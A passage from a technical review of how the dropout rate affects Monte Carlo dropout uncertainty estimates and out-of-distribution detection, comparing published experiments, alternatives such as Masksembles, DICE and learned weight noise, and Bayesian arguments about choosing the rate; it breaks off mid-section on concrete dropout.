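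The standard deviation of the predictions grew with the dropout rate. The error of the averaged prediction was lowest at rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, close to the training rate. At higher rates, the error rose until it exceeded the error with dropout off. The averaged prediction also moved away from the prediction made without dropout as the rate changed, as expected in a network with nonlinear layers.

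Luna and colleagues also calculated 95% intervals, which extend 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the average. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the intervals missed the true value in all four districts reported in detail. At 0.8, all four intervals contained it but were too wide to be of much use. For one district with a true value of $178,000, the interval ran from about −$21,000 to $449,000.

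The next table gives the standard deviation for these four districts in thousands of dollars, with 100 passes.

| True value | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 28.9 | 40.3 | 65.2 | 128 | 156 |
| $39,800 | 24.6 | 34.6 | 46.7 | 67.4 | 73.7 |
| $178,000 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 61.7 | 120 |
| $178,000 | 8.4 | 13.2 | 32.1 | 57.2 | 101 |

At every dropout rate shown, the averaged prediction was wrong by more than $110,000 for the $500,000 and $39,800 districts and by less than $70,000 for the other two. A useful uncertainty score should therefore be higher for the two districts with the larger errors. The spread was higher for them at rates from 0.1 to 0.7, but the relative difference shrank as the rate rose. The $39,800 district had 2.6 times the spread of the first $178,000 district at a rate of 0.1, 1.4 times at 0.5 and 1.1 times at 0.7. At 0.8, the $39,800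 district had the smallest spread of the four.

Four districts are too few to establish a trend, and all of them came from the same source as the training data. But a detector that flagged the inputs with the largest spread would have caught the two worst predictions at lower dropout rates and missed one of them at a rate of 0.8.

Ulmer (2019), in *Recoding latent sentence representations*, trained recurrent networks (LSTMs) to predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, at dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6. The estimated uncertainty late in training, averaged over four runs per rate, was highest at the lowest rates. The dropout rate had no clear effect on how well the networks predicted the next word.

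Ulmer's explanation is that a higher rate sets more outputs to zero, which flattens the averaged prediction. But a flatter prediction would make uncertainty rise with the rate, and in the experiment it fell.

The result is hard to interpret and is weak evidence about MC dropout in general. During both training and testing, a correction mechanism changed the network's hidden state at each word in a direction meant to lower the estimated uncertainty. The estimate also reached values in the hundreds, so it was not ordinary predictive entropy, which can't exceed 13.8 even for a prediction over a million words. Ulmer didn't test unfamiliar text.

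### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in what they measured and in whether training used the same dropout rate as prediction.

| Task | Rates | Training rate | Measure | Effect of a higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue requests | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 throughout | F1 on unsupported requests | Better up to 0.7, slightly worse at 0.8 |
| Image classification | 0.1 to 0.9 | Same as prediction | Average precision on the network's errors | Mostly flat up to 0.7, then worse |
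| House values | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5 throughout | Spread and error | More spread, lowest error at 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Next words | 0.1 to 0.6 | Varied with the experiment | Estimated uncertainty | Lower uncertainty |

Weiss and Tonella trained a new network each time they raised the dropout rate, and that network may have been less accurate. Their results therefore combine the effect of noisier passes with the effect of training at a higher rate. Wu and colleagues changed the rate only at prediction time. This difference may explain why a rate of 0.7 helped in one experiment and not in the other.

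The experiments on dialogue requests and house values both kept the training dropout rate at 0.5, but the best rate for prediction differed because the experiments had different goals. Predicting house values well requires the average prediction to stay close to the right answer, which eventually becomes harder as the rate moves away from 0.5 in either direction. Unsupported requests are detectable when their predictions flatten more than those for supported requests. At 0.7, the predictions for supported requests also became flatter, but the difference in flatness still grew.

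The benefit of dropout probably also depends on the task. When a network misclassifies an ordinary digit, the digit is often ambiguous, and a single pass may already give an uncertain softmax output, in which case dropout adds little. Dropout may be more useful when the network gives a confident answer to an unseen class and that answer depends on only a few units, because dropping those units can change it. If so, a high rate would help more with detecting unseen classes than with detecting the network's own mistakes.

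The number of passes explains at most part of the advantage of higher dropout rates. Testing with few passes favours higher rates, but in the dialogue experiment a rate of 0.7 kept most of its advantage even with 1,000 passes.

These differences make the results compatible, but the results don't show whether dropout rates around 0.9 would improve detection. The only one of the four experiments with unseen classes stopped at 0.8, and the two that reached 0.9 included none.

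### What MC dropout adds to simpler scores

Changing the dropout rate can affect detection only as much as MC dropout itself does, and a large test on ImageNet suggests that MC dropout often has little effect. In *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) studied 525 classifiers trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They tested them on photographs of other classes from a larger version of ImageNet, excluding any class that overlapped with a known one. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class.

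For each classifier, they ranked the unseen classes by the average confidence the classifier gave them. From this ranking they chose 11 groups of 1,000 classes, ranging from easy to hard to detect. They rebuilt the groups whenever they changed the score, so that no score was tested on classes selected to be hard for a different one.

MC dropout, with 30 passes and predictive entropy, did better than softmax confidence, especially on the easier groups. Galil and colleagues then compared it with entropy from a single pass with dropout off. Against this stronger baseline, MC dropout was only slightly better at most difficulty levels, although it helped or hurt a few classifiers a lot. In Wu and colleagues' results, too, entropy alone gave most of the improvement over softmax confidence.

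Galil and colleagues don't state the dropout rates. They used publicly available pretrained networks, whose developers presumably chose the rates for accuracy and may have kept them low. Their comparison measures the benefit of MC dropout as people usually apply it, and different rates might have changed the result.

On the hardest group, detection was close to chance for all the classifiers. One unseen class, the viceroy butterfly, looks almost exactly like a known class, the monarch. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy photographs as monarchs. Dropout is unlikely to help much in such cases, as with the fox that resembles a dog.

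Galil and colleagues found that accuracy was more strongly associated with detection than any other factor they examined. The rank correlation was 0.65 across all classifiers, and between 0.34 and 0.43 among the most accurate fifth. This is a reason for caution about dropout rates high enough to reduce accuracy, though it doesn't prove that making a particular network less accurate would also make it worse at detection.

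MC dropout also had no clear advantage when Weiss and Tonella used it to detect a network's mistakes. They ranked 15 combinations of method and score by how well each balanced accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share of inputs accepted. Across the three tasks on which they trained their own networks, the four MC dropout scores had average ranks of 6.1 to 7.3 (lower is better), and the three scores from an ordinary network had average ranks of 6.2 to 6.7. Deep ensembles did best, with an average rank of 2.8 for their best score.

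Other detectors use the distance between an input's features and those of the training images, which requires neither dropout nor repeated passes. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared several methods using ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The MC dropout version applied dropout at a rate of 0.5 before the final layer, ran 20 passes and used mutual information as its score. The OOD images were photographs of house numbers, images from 50 unrelated classes, and random noise.

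A nearest-neighbour detector, which flags an image when its features are far from those of every training image, had an average AUROC of 0.897, and an ensemble of five networks had 0.883. Ray's method, which measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class, reached 0.948 and did better than all the other methods, including MC dropout. However, Ray trained the last stage of this method partly on 5,000 house-number photographs, which were one of the three kinds of test image. The nearest-neighbour result is therefore a better indication of what feature distances can achieve without examples of OOD images.

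Ray also tried adding a training penalty that pulls images of the same class closer together in feature space. The penalty improved accuracy but lowered the average AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Accuracy and detection may therefore be correlated across a large collection of networks even though a change that improves one doesn't always improve the other.

### Detection when false alarms must be rare

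A detector can have a good AUROC and still be impractical, because AUROC covers every threshold, including those that flag a large share of familiar inputs. A service that processes a million familiar images a day would raise 10,000 false alarms if it flagged just 1% of them.

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, considered only thresholds that flag at most 1% of familiar images. They trained an ensemble of five separate networks, ran ten dropout passes through each, and used the mutual information across all 50 outputs as the score.

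They report the area under the part of the ROC curve below a false-positive rate of 1%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A rescaled value of s means that the detector catches, on average over these thresholds, a fraction of about 2s − 1 of the OOD images. For example, 0.53 means about 6%, and 0.75 means about half.

The table gives the results for ordinary training and for adversarial training, which adds images altered to cause wrong answers.

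| Training images | OOD images | Ordinary training, dropout on | Adversarial training, dropout off | Adversarial training, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| MNIST digits | Random noise | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Random noise | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
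| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| House numbers | Random noise | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Adaptiope photographs | 0.53 | – | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | Random noise | 0.67 | – | 0.77 |

Everett and colleagues conclude that existing methods fail to detect OOD images reliably at these thresholds, even when the images are pure noise. Detection varies widely between pairs of data sets. With ordinary training, the digit ensemble caught only about 6% of the noise images, but the ensembles trained on clothing and on CIFAR-10 caught nearly all of them. Swapping the training and OOD images could also change the result greatly, from 0.62 for a digit ensemble shown clothing to 0.97 for a clothing ensemble shown digits.

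These results don't show whether a higher dropout rate would help, because Everett and colleagues didn't vary or report the rate. The results do suggest that dropout can add useful information at low false-positive rates. The two columns for adversarial training describe the same kind of ensemble with dropout off and on, and turning it on improved detection in all eight comparisons. Some of this gain may come from calculating mutual information from 50 outputs instead of five.

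## Can fragility be had without losing accuracy?

A high dropout rate can lower accuracy by making single passes unreliable and, if also used in training, by leading to worse weights. A system can avoid both problems by training at an ordinary rate, answering with dropout off, and using high-rate passes only to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Other designs replace random dropout with fixed masks, noise of a learned size, or a deliberate choice of which weights to remove.

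### Dropout as an alarm only

The simplest design needs no new training method:

1. Run the input once with dropout off and keep the answer.
2. Run it T more times at a high dropout rate.
3. Raise an alarm if too many of these passes disagree with the answer.

The answers are as accurate as the full network's, whatever dropout rate the detector uses. Detection takes T extra passes per input, and false alarms can discard correct answers.

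The difficulty is the mismatch between the dropout rate used in training and the rate used to detect unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. On a familiar image, the total is −1 with dropout off, and the squares of the individual contributions sum to 1. Dropout then adds noise to the total with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.1 this is 0.33, so the unit almost always stays at zero. At 0.9 it is 3, and the unit's average output rises to about 0.76 (using a normal approximation).

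If many units change like this, the next layer receives patterns unlike any in training, even though the image is ordinary. Training did not make the sub-networks agree at that dropout rate, so their predictions may disagree on familiar inputs too.

How much this matters presumably depends on the gap between the training and prediction rates. When Wu and colleagues raised the rate from 0.5 in training to 0.7 at prediction time, the variance of the dropout multiplier rose from 1 to 2.3, and detection improved. Going from 0.1 to 0.9 raises that variance from 0.11 to 9, a factor of 81.

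### Dropout added after training

Many existing networks were trained without dropout. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) cites earlier findings that the best dropout rate for estimating uncertainty is the one used in training, but these networks have no such rate. It instead fits the rate after training by minimising the negative log-likelihood of the correct labels. This loss is high when the predicted spread is much smaller or much larger than the actual errors. The fitted rate should therefore suit the network's errors on the data used for fitting, but it isn't necessarily the best rate for separating familiar inputs from OOD ones.

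*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compares dropout added after training with ordinary MC dropout on regression tasks, including crowd counting. The added dropout can compete with MC dropout only if its uncertainty estimate is multiplied by a suitable factor. This scaling can improve calibration but not AUROC, because it doesn't change the ranking of the inputs.

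A further option is to switch dropout on in a trained network and then train it a little more. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, did this with three object detectors, networks that locate and label the objects in a photograph. They also tried dropping whole blocks of layers instead of single units. A residual block adds the result of some layers, F(x), to its own input x. Stochastic depth randomly skips those layers:

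$$\text{output} = x + \frac{b}{1-p}\,F(x), \qquad b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When b is 0, the input goes through unchanged, so the network's depth varies from pass to pass. The method works only in networks with such blocks. As in MC dropout, Müller and colleagues kept skipping blocks at prediction time and averaged up to 20 passes.

For two of the detectors, YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, only the modified layers were trained, for 20 passes through the training data. With minimal extra training, the detectors were so fragile that only drop rates of about 0.01 were practical. This is direct evidence of the mismatch at drop rates far below 0.9.

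The table shows the settings that best balanced accuracy against the ranking of errors. Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. The last column shows the precision of the detections that remain after discarding the most uncertain ones, averaged over all shares discarded. Higher is better for both.

| Detector | What each pass drops | Drop rate | mAP | Precision after discarding |
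|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Units | 0.20 | 0.270 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | Blocks | 0.10 | 0.266 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | Units | 0.20 | 0.505 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | Blocks | 0.05 | 0.496 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | Units | 0.20 | 0.484 | 0.726 |
| RT-DETRx | Blocks | 0.20 | 0.463 | 0.784 |

Dropping blocks improved the ranking of errors in all three detectors and lowered mAP by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The comparison is best controlled for RT-DETRx, where both versions used the same dropout rate, layers and confidence threshold. The thresholds differed for the other two detectors, and Müller and colleagues found that the threshold affects this trade-off more than any other setting.

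The last column measures how well uncertainty identifies a detector's mistakes, which is a different task from OOD detection. They also tested the detectors on sketches, cartoons, tattoos and other unusual images of the same kinds of object. Faster R-CNN's predictive entropy nearly doubled between ordinary photographs and tattoos, from 0.80 to 1.57, but the other two detectors' entropy rose only slightly while their accuracy fell sharply. Dropping blocks and dropping units gave nearly identical results here. In Faster R-CNN, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to about 0.3 significantly reduced mAP without a matching improvement in the uncertainty estimates.

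### A few fixed masks

Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that drawing a new mask for every training example makes predictions too similar, because each unit has to work with every possible combination of other units. Their method, Masksembles, uses a small number of masks that never change:

1. Before training, create N masks for a layer. Each keeps M units, chosen at random from M × S positions. Delete any position that no mask keeps.
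2. For each training example, pick one of the N masks at random.
3. At prediction time, run the input once with each mask and average the N outputs.

With four masks, each sub-network gets about a quarter of the training examples. The setting S controls how much the masks overlap. Two masks share M/S units on average and together cover 2M − M/S, so the overlap as a share of all the units they cover is approximately

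$$\frac{M/S}{2M - M/S} = \frac{1}{2S-1}$$

Each mask removes a fraction 1 − 1/S of the positions. At S = 2 it removes half of them and the overlap between masks is a third, and at S = 10 it removes 90% and the overlap is about 5%. At S = 1 all the masks are identical, giving a single network. When S is very large, the masks share almost no units, much like an ensemble of separate networks. If the number of masks, N, grows without limit instead, the method becomes MC dropout at a rate of 1 − 1/S.

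Durasov and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as OOD images. Every method except the single network averaged four outputs.

| | Single network | MC dropout | Masksembles | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 90% | 92% | 92% |
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Relative size | 1 | 1 | 2.3 | 4 |
| Training time, minutes | 10 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

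Masksembles matched the separate networks at little more than half their size and well under half the training time. Some of its advantage over MC dropout may come from having 2.3 times as many weights. The MC dropout network used a dropout rate of only about 0.1, the best rate found in a search, so the comparison doesn't show how a rate of 0.9 would have done.

In another test, they kept the number of active units per pass constant while raising S from 1 to 4, so that each mask removed up to 75% of the positions. Accuracy, calibration and OOD detection all improved gradually, from the level of a single network towards that of an ensemble. A network can therefore have good accuracy when a mask removes most of a layer, if the layer is wide enough that sufficient units remain. This agrees with Srivastava and colleagues' rule for widening dropout layers.

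If the layer can't grow, removing more channels lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with the total size fixed, a single ResNet-50 reached 71% accuracy. Masksembles reached 72%, 71% and 70% with mask overlaps of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, which by the formula means removing about 18%, 54% and 67% of the channels. MC dropout reached 69%, and an ensemble four times the size reached 74%. These results cover accuracy and calibration, not OOD detection.

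### Learning how much noise the weights tolerate

Masksembles requires a new network, whereas Singh and Mishra (2021), in *Probabilistic Trust Intervals for Out of Distribution Detection*, start from a trained one and keep its weights unchanged. For each weight $\mu_i$, they learn a noise level $\sigma_i$ and draw random versions of the weight from a normal distribution around $\mu_i$. The weight's trust interval is the range within $3\sigma_i$ of $\mu_i$, which contains nearly all the draws. One draw for each weight gives a variant of the network, which they call a sibling.

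Training changes only the noise levels, using familiar data, and minimises

$$\text{average loss of the siblings} + \pi_1 s^2 - \pi_2 \log \sigma$$

The first term keeps the siblings accurate. The second term penalises disagreement on familiar inputs, since $s^2$ is the variance of the siblings' softmax outputs. These two terms alone would push all the noise to zero, making the siblings identical and useless for detection. The third term prevents this by rewarding larger noise levels. The noise therefore grows about as large as it can without disrupting predictions on familiar inputs. No term limits disagreement on OOD inputs, so it can be much larger there.

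This is the same reasoning as in the high-dropout proposal, except that each weight gets its own noise level. Dropout usually applies a single rate to a whole layer, regardless of how sensitive the predictions are to individual weights.

The table compares ordinary softmax confidence with trust intervals, using two siblings. The "after" accuracy is that of one randomly drawn sibling. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, but the paper's main text doesn't specify which group counts as positive.

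| Network, training images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | OOD images | FPR95, softmax confidence | FPR95, trust intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 98.5% | 98.5% | Clothing | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.7% | CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 67.4% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.7% | 91.4% | CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.6% | CIFAR-100 | 70.2% | 68.7% |
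| Small network, house numbers | 95.9% | 94.4% | CIFAR-10 | 43.8% | 37.0% |

Accuracy hardly changed except on house numbers, and a system could avoid that loss by answering with the original weights. Detection improved most for clothing, which looks nothing like digits. The improvement was much smaller for CIFAR-100, whose photographs look more like those in CIFAR-10. When a house-number network was shown handwritten digits from the CMATERDB collection, a pair not in the table, trust intervals did slightly worse than softmax confidence (51% against 49%).

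Learning the noise levels seems to matter. When Singh and Mishra added the same strong noise to every weight of the MNIST network, accuracy fell from 98% to about 10%, which is chance. When they used much weaker noise, detection was poor. The FPR95 on clothing images was about 55%, compared with 12.5% for the learned noise. They consider it nearly impossible to set the strength by hand.

Their detection score has a weakness of its own. If $\alpha_k$ is the siblings' average probability for class k and $\beta_k$ is its standard deviation, they measure agreement by

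$$\frac{1}{\sum_k \beta_k^2/\alpha_k} + \frac{1}{-\sum_k \alpha_k \ln \alpha_k}$$

and flag inputs for which this is low. The first denominator is roughly twice the mutual information when the siblings differ only slightly, and the second is the predictive entropy. Because the formula adds the two fractions, an input gets a low value only if its disagreement and its entropy are both substantial. If an OOD input makes every sibling return the same flat prediction, as Kang and colleagues' results suggest can happen, the first fraction is enormous and the detector accepts the input.

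### Choosing what to remove

Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, remove as much as a very high dropout rate does, but they remove the same weights every time. The method applies only to the last layer, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get each class's raw output:

1. For every weight in the last layer, compute its average contribution (weight times feature value) over the training data.
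2. Keep the weights with the largest contributions and set the rest to zero.
3. Compute the raw outputs $z_k$ with the remaining weights, and score the input by $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$. This quantity, the negative of the so-called energy, is usually higher for familiar inputs.
4. If the input passes, classify it with the original last layer.

The last step guarantees that accepted inputs get the same answer as before. Sun and Li varied the sparsity, the share of weights set to zero, from 0.1 to 0.99. They also measured accuracy when the reduced layer classifies the inputs. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted as familiar, averaged over several OOD image sets.

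| Sparsity | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.6% | 0.946 | 94.5% | 58.4% | 0.862 | 75.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.9% | 0.949 | 94.3% | 40.3% | 0.894 | 73.4% |
| 0.3 | 21.8% | 0.949 | 94.4% | 34.7% | 0.907 | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 21.8% | 0.949 | 94.4% | 34.6% | 0.908 | 73.8% |
| 0.7 | 21.8% | 0.949 | 94.4% | 34.8% | 0.908 | 73.8% |
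| 0.9 | 21.8% | 0.949 | 94.4% | 40.1% | 0.891 | 73.4% |
| 0.99 | 57.6% | 0.843 | 60.8% | 75.8% | 0.661 | 63.3% |

Removing the first tenth of the weights gave nearly all the improvement on CIFAR-10 and about three-quarters of it on ImageNet. Raising the sparsity from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed the results on CIFAR-10, presumably because most of the weights contribute almost nothing to the outputs. The last layer has 342 features and 10 classes, so a sparsity of 0.9 leaves about 34 weights per class. At 0.99, only three or four remain, and both detection and accuracy collapse.

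They chose the sparsity using images of pure random noise in place of real OOD images. This gave 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.7 for ImageNet. Both values perform close to the best in the table, but for CIFAR-10 any value from 0.1 to 0.9 would have done about as well.

A sparsity of 0.9 may look like support for a dropout rate of 0.9, but the experiments suggest otherwise. Sun and Li also removed weights or whole units at random, with the same score. The table gives FPR95. (The CIFAR figures for DICE are averages over five runs, so the one for CIFAR-10 differs slightly from the earlier table.)

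| What is removed | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, sparsity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.6% | 68.5% | 58.4% |
| Random units | 86.6% | 85.6% | 83.9% |
| Random weights | 62.1% | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| Weights closest to zero | 24.3% | 59.9% | 52.8% |
| Weights with the smallest contributions (DICE) | 20.8% | 49.7% | 34.8% |

On average, detection was much worse after removing weights at random than after removing none. Sun and Li attribute DICE's success to reduced noise. In their measurements, OOD images activate many features that matter little for the class in question, and these features' contributions vary a lot from image to image. The variations add up in the raw output, so some OOD images get high scores by chance. If the contributions are independent, removing a weight reduces the variance of the output by the variance of that weight's contribution.

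Suppose that each of the 342 features contributes an amount to one class's output that varies around zero across OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The output then has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If DICE kept 34 of the features, this would fall to about 0.6, a third of the original. Standard dropout at a rate of 0.9 would keep a random tenth of the features and multiply each by 10, raising the standard deviation to about 5.8, three times the original.

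Neither DICE nor the score in these tests depends on disagreement between passes. The tests of random removal apparently didn't compare repeated passes, so disagreement could still be a useful signal at the same rates.

### How much dropout an answer survives

A detector can also measure fragility directly, by removing more and more units until the answer changes. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) apply this to language models given extra training in one specialised field. They define dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of a layer's units whose removal changes the model's answer. They hypothesise that a specialised model stores knowledge of its own field more redundantly, so its answers to familiar questions should survive the removal of more units.

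For each question, the test works as follows:

1. Generate an answer with nothing removed. This is the answer the user sees, so accuracy is unaffected unless the question is flagged.
2. In one layer, find the 30 neurons that were most active while the model produced the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer.
3. Remove five of them and generate a new answer, then remove five more, and so on. A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, judges each time whether the meaning has changed.
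4. Set the score to 1 minus the fraction removed when the answer first changes.
5. Compare this score with those of a calibration set of familiar questions.

The comparison gives a p-value. For n calibration questions it is

$$\frac{(\text{number with a score at least as high}) + 1}{n+1}$$

If 3 of 99 calibration questions have a score at least as high, the p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. Gupta and colleagues repeat this for three layers, average the p-values and double the result. The doubling keeps the guarantee valid even though the layers' results are related. If the final value is below a chosen threshold ε, the detector flags the question.

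The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with known ones. It caps the probability of flagging a familiar question at ε, so a threshold of 0.05 allows at most 5% false alarms on average. This requires the new familiar questions and the calibration questions to be independent draws from the same source. If doctors start asking about a new treatment, even questions within the model's field may no longer meet this condition. The guarantee also doesn't cover how many OOD questions the detector catches, and it would hold even if the score were pure noise.

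They tested EYE-LLaMA, a model for eye medicine, and MentaLLaMA, a model for mental health. The OOD questions came from research on COVID-19 and from Indian medical entrance exams. AUROC was 0.83 and 0.91 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.95 and 0.96 for MentaLLaMA. False alarms stayed within the limit at every threshold for EYE-LLaMA but exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds for MentaLLaMA. They attribute the excess to calibration questions that didn't represent the training data well enough.

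For EYE-LLaMA on exam questions, the raw score from one layer had an AUROC of 0.54, while the p-value from the same layer had 0.83. This gap is hard to explain, because a p-value only restates where a score ranks among the calibration scores and should leave AUROC almost unchanged. Questions whose answers never change have no defined p-value, and some of the gap might come from differences in how the two versions treat them. All the baselines were variants of the same method, so the experiments don't show whether tolerance works better than a simple confidence score.

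The detector may also be responding partly to the format of the questions. In a separate analysis, multiple-choice answers changed after fewer removals than free-text answers did. The exam questions are all multiple-choice, and detection for EYE-LLaMA was better on them than on the free-text COVID-19 questions.

The test also removes at most 30 neurons. Both systems build on LLaMA 2, and even the smallest model in that family has 4,096 units in each layer's output, so 30 neurons are less than 1% of a layer. The test removes the most active neurons, whereas dropout at a rate of 0.9 would remove nine in ten units at random. Removing these few neurons changed most answers in the layers examined, even on familiar questions. In the earliest of the three layers, about 91% of EYE-LLaMA's answers to calibration questions changed after 30 or fewer neurons were removed.

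## How should the dropout rate be chosen for uncertainty estimates?

The best dropout rate depends on the purpose of the uncertainty estimates. If they are meant to match a network's errors on familiar data, the usual approach is to fit the rate to that data, which mostly gives rates of 0.5 or lower. If they are meant to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using familiar data alone can lead to the wrong rate, so the choice also requires examples of unfamiliar inputs.

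### What the rate means in the Bayesian account

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's weights before any data are observed. Updating the prior with the training data gives a posterior, which assigns more probability to weights that fit the data well. Computing the posterior exactly is impractical for a large network, so variational inference searches a simpler family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior.

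Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training approximately does this, with random masks supplying the simpler distribution. Dropout at rate p turns each weight w into either 0 or w/(1−p), so the weight's distribution has mean w and standard deviation $|w|\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rate therefore sets the width of the distribution relative to the size of the weight. In the Bayesian account, a rate of 0.9 means that each weight still has a standard deviation of three times its size after training. That much uncertainty could be reasonable if the network was trained on ten examples, but it is hard to justify if it was trained on a million.

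The high-dropout proposal is instead to raise the rate so that predictions disagree, regardless of what the data imply about the weights. The disagreement may still be a useful detection score, but the Bayesian account no longer justifies interpreting it as uncertainty about the network's weights.

Training can partly offset the choice of rate, because smaller weights reduce the spread of predictions. In one of Gal and Ghahramani's regression experiments, networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 differed in uncertainty early in training but were almost indistinguishable by the end. This effect is limited because very small weights can't fit the data.

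### Osband's objection

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. Suppose we start with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads, and half the tosses come up heads. The posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.14 after 10 tosses and 0.016 after 1,000.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions across dropout masks doesn't necessarily shrink as data are added. Their proof compares a data set with a larger one that contains many copies of every example. The average loss is the same for both, so the best weights and the resulting spread are the same too.

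They acknowledge that the example is somewhat contrived, since new data are rarely exact copies of old data. The example also assumes that the penalty on large weights stays fixed as the data set grows. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation the penalty shrinks, so the best weights could change. But a weaker penalty allows larger weights, so this is no reason to expect a smaller spread.

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out the spread for a very simple network, correcting an earlier calculation by Osband. The network adds up K weights, with dropout on each, and learns to output the average $\bar y$ of a set of numbers. Converted to the rescaling used above, its variance across passes after training is

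$$\frac{K\,p\,(1-p)\,\bar y^2}{\big(K(1-p)+p\big)^2}$$

The formula contains neither the amount of data nor how much the data vary. Verdoja and Kyrki tested it with 500 weights and two sets of 3,200 numbers, each averaging 10. The table compares the standard deviation across passes with the standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain an average is.

| | Numbers with standard deviation 1 | Numbers with standard deviation 10 |
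|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| Measured spread at a dropout rate of 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Measured spread at a dropout rate of 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Dropout rate that would match the standard error | 0.0016 | 0.14 |

(The first row uses the standard formula for an average, and the last row uses the variance formula above.)

The second average is ten times as uncertain as the first, but the spread across passes is almost the same. The two data sets would need very different dropout rates for the spread to match the standard error.

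The usual reply to Osband's objection is that the dropout rate must be tuned or learned. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) agree that the rate should fall as data accumulate, reaching zero with unlimited data. Osband and colleagues grant that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it comes to exact inference.

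This reply creates a problem for OOD detection, because as the dropout rate falls towards zero, the predictions from different passes converge on every input, including unfamiliar ones.

### Tuning on held-out likelihood

The standard way to tune the rate is a grid search, which trains a network at each of several rates and compares them on validation data held out from training. For a classifier, the comparison uses the average log-likelihood over V validation examples:

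$$\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V} \ln \bar p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $\bar p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the predicted probability of the correct class, averaged over the dropout passes. A higher log-likelihood is better, and both overconfidence and underconfidence lower it. If a two-class network is right 90% of the time, its log-likelihood is −0.33 when its confidence is always 90%, −0.47 when it is always 99%, and −0.55 when it is always 60%.

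In regression experiments, Gal and Ghahramani used validation log-likelihood to choose the level of noise in the data, which is set separately from the dropout rate and also affects the width of the predictions. They used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005 because the networks had just 50 hidden units and the data sets were fairly small. Even these rates raised the average test log-likelihood on a data set of Boston house prices, from −2.59 without dropout to −2.46 with it. The image classifiers that Osawa and colleagues tuned also ended up with low dropout rates, of 0.1 and 0.05.

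Grid search takes a lot of computation if each layer can have its own rate. Six candidate rates for each of five layers give 7,776 combinations, and each requires a new training run. Grid search is also unsuitable for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Weighted Q-Learning* (2020) points out that the data change as the system improves, so there is no fixed validation set to tune on.

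### Learning the rate during training

Concrete dropout, the method of Gal and colleagues, learns a separate rate for each layer along with the weights. Training minimises the following quantity, written here for the weights w that the network uses with dropout off:

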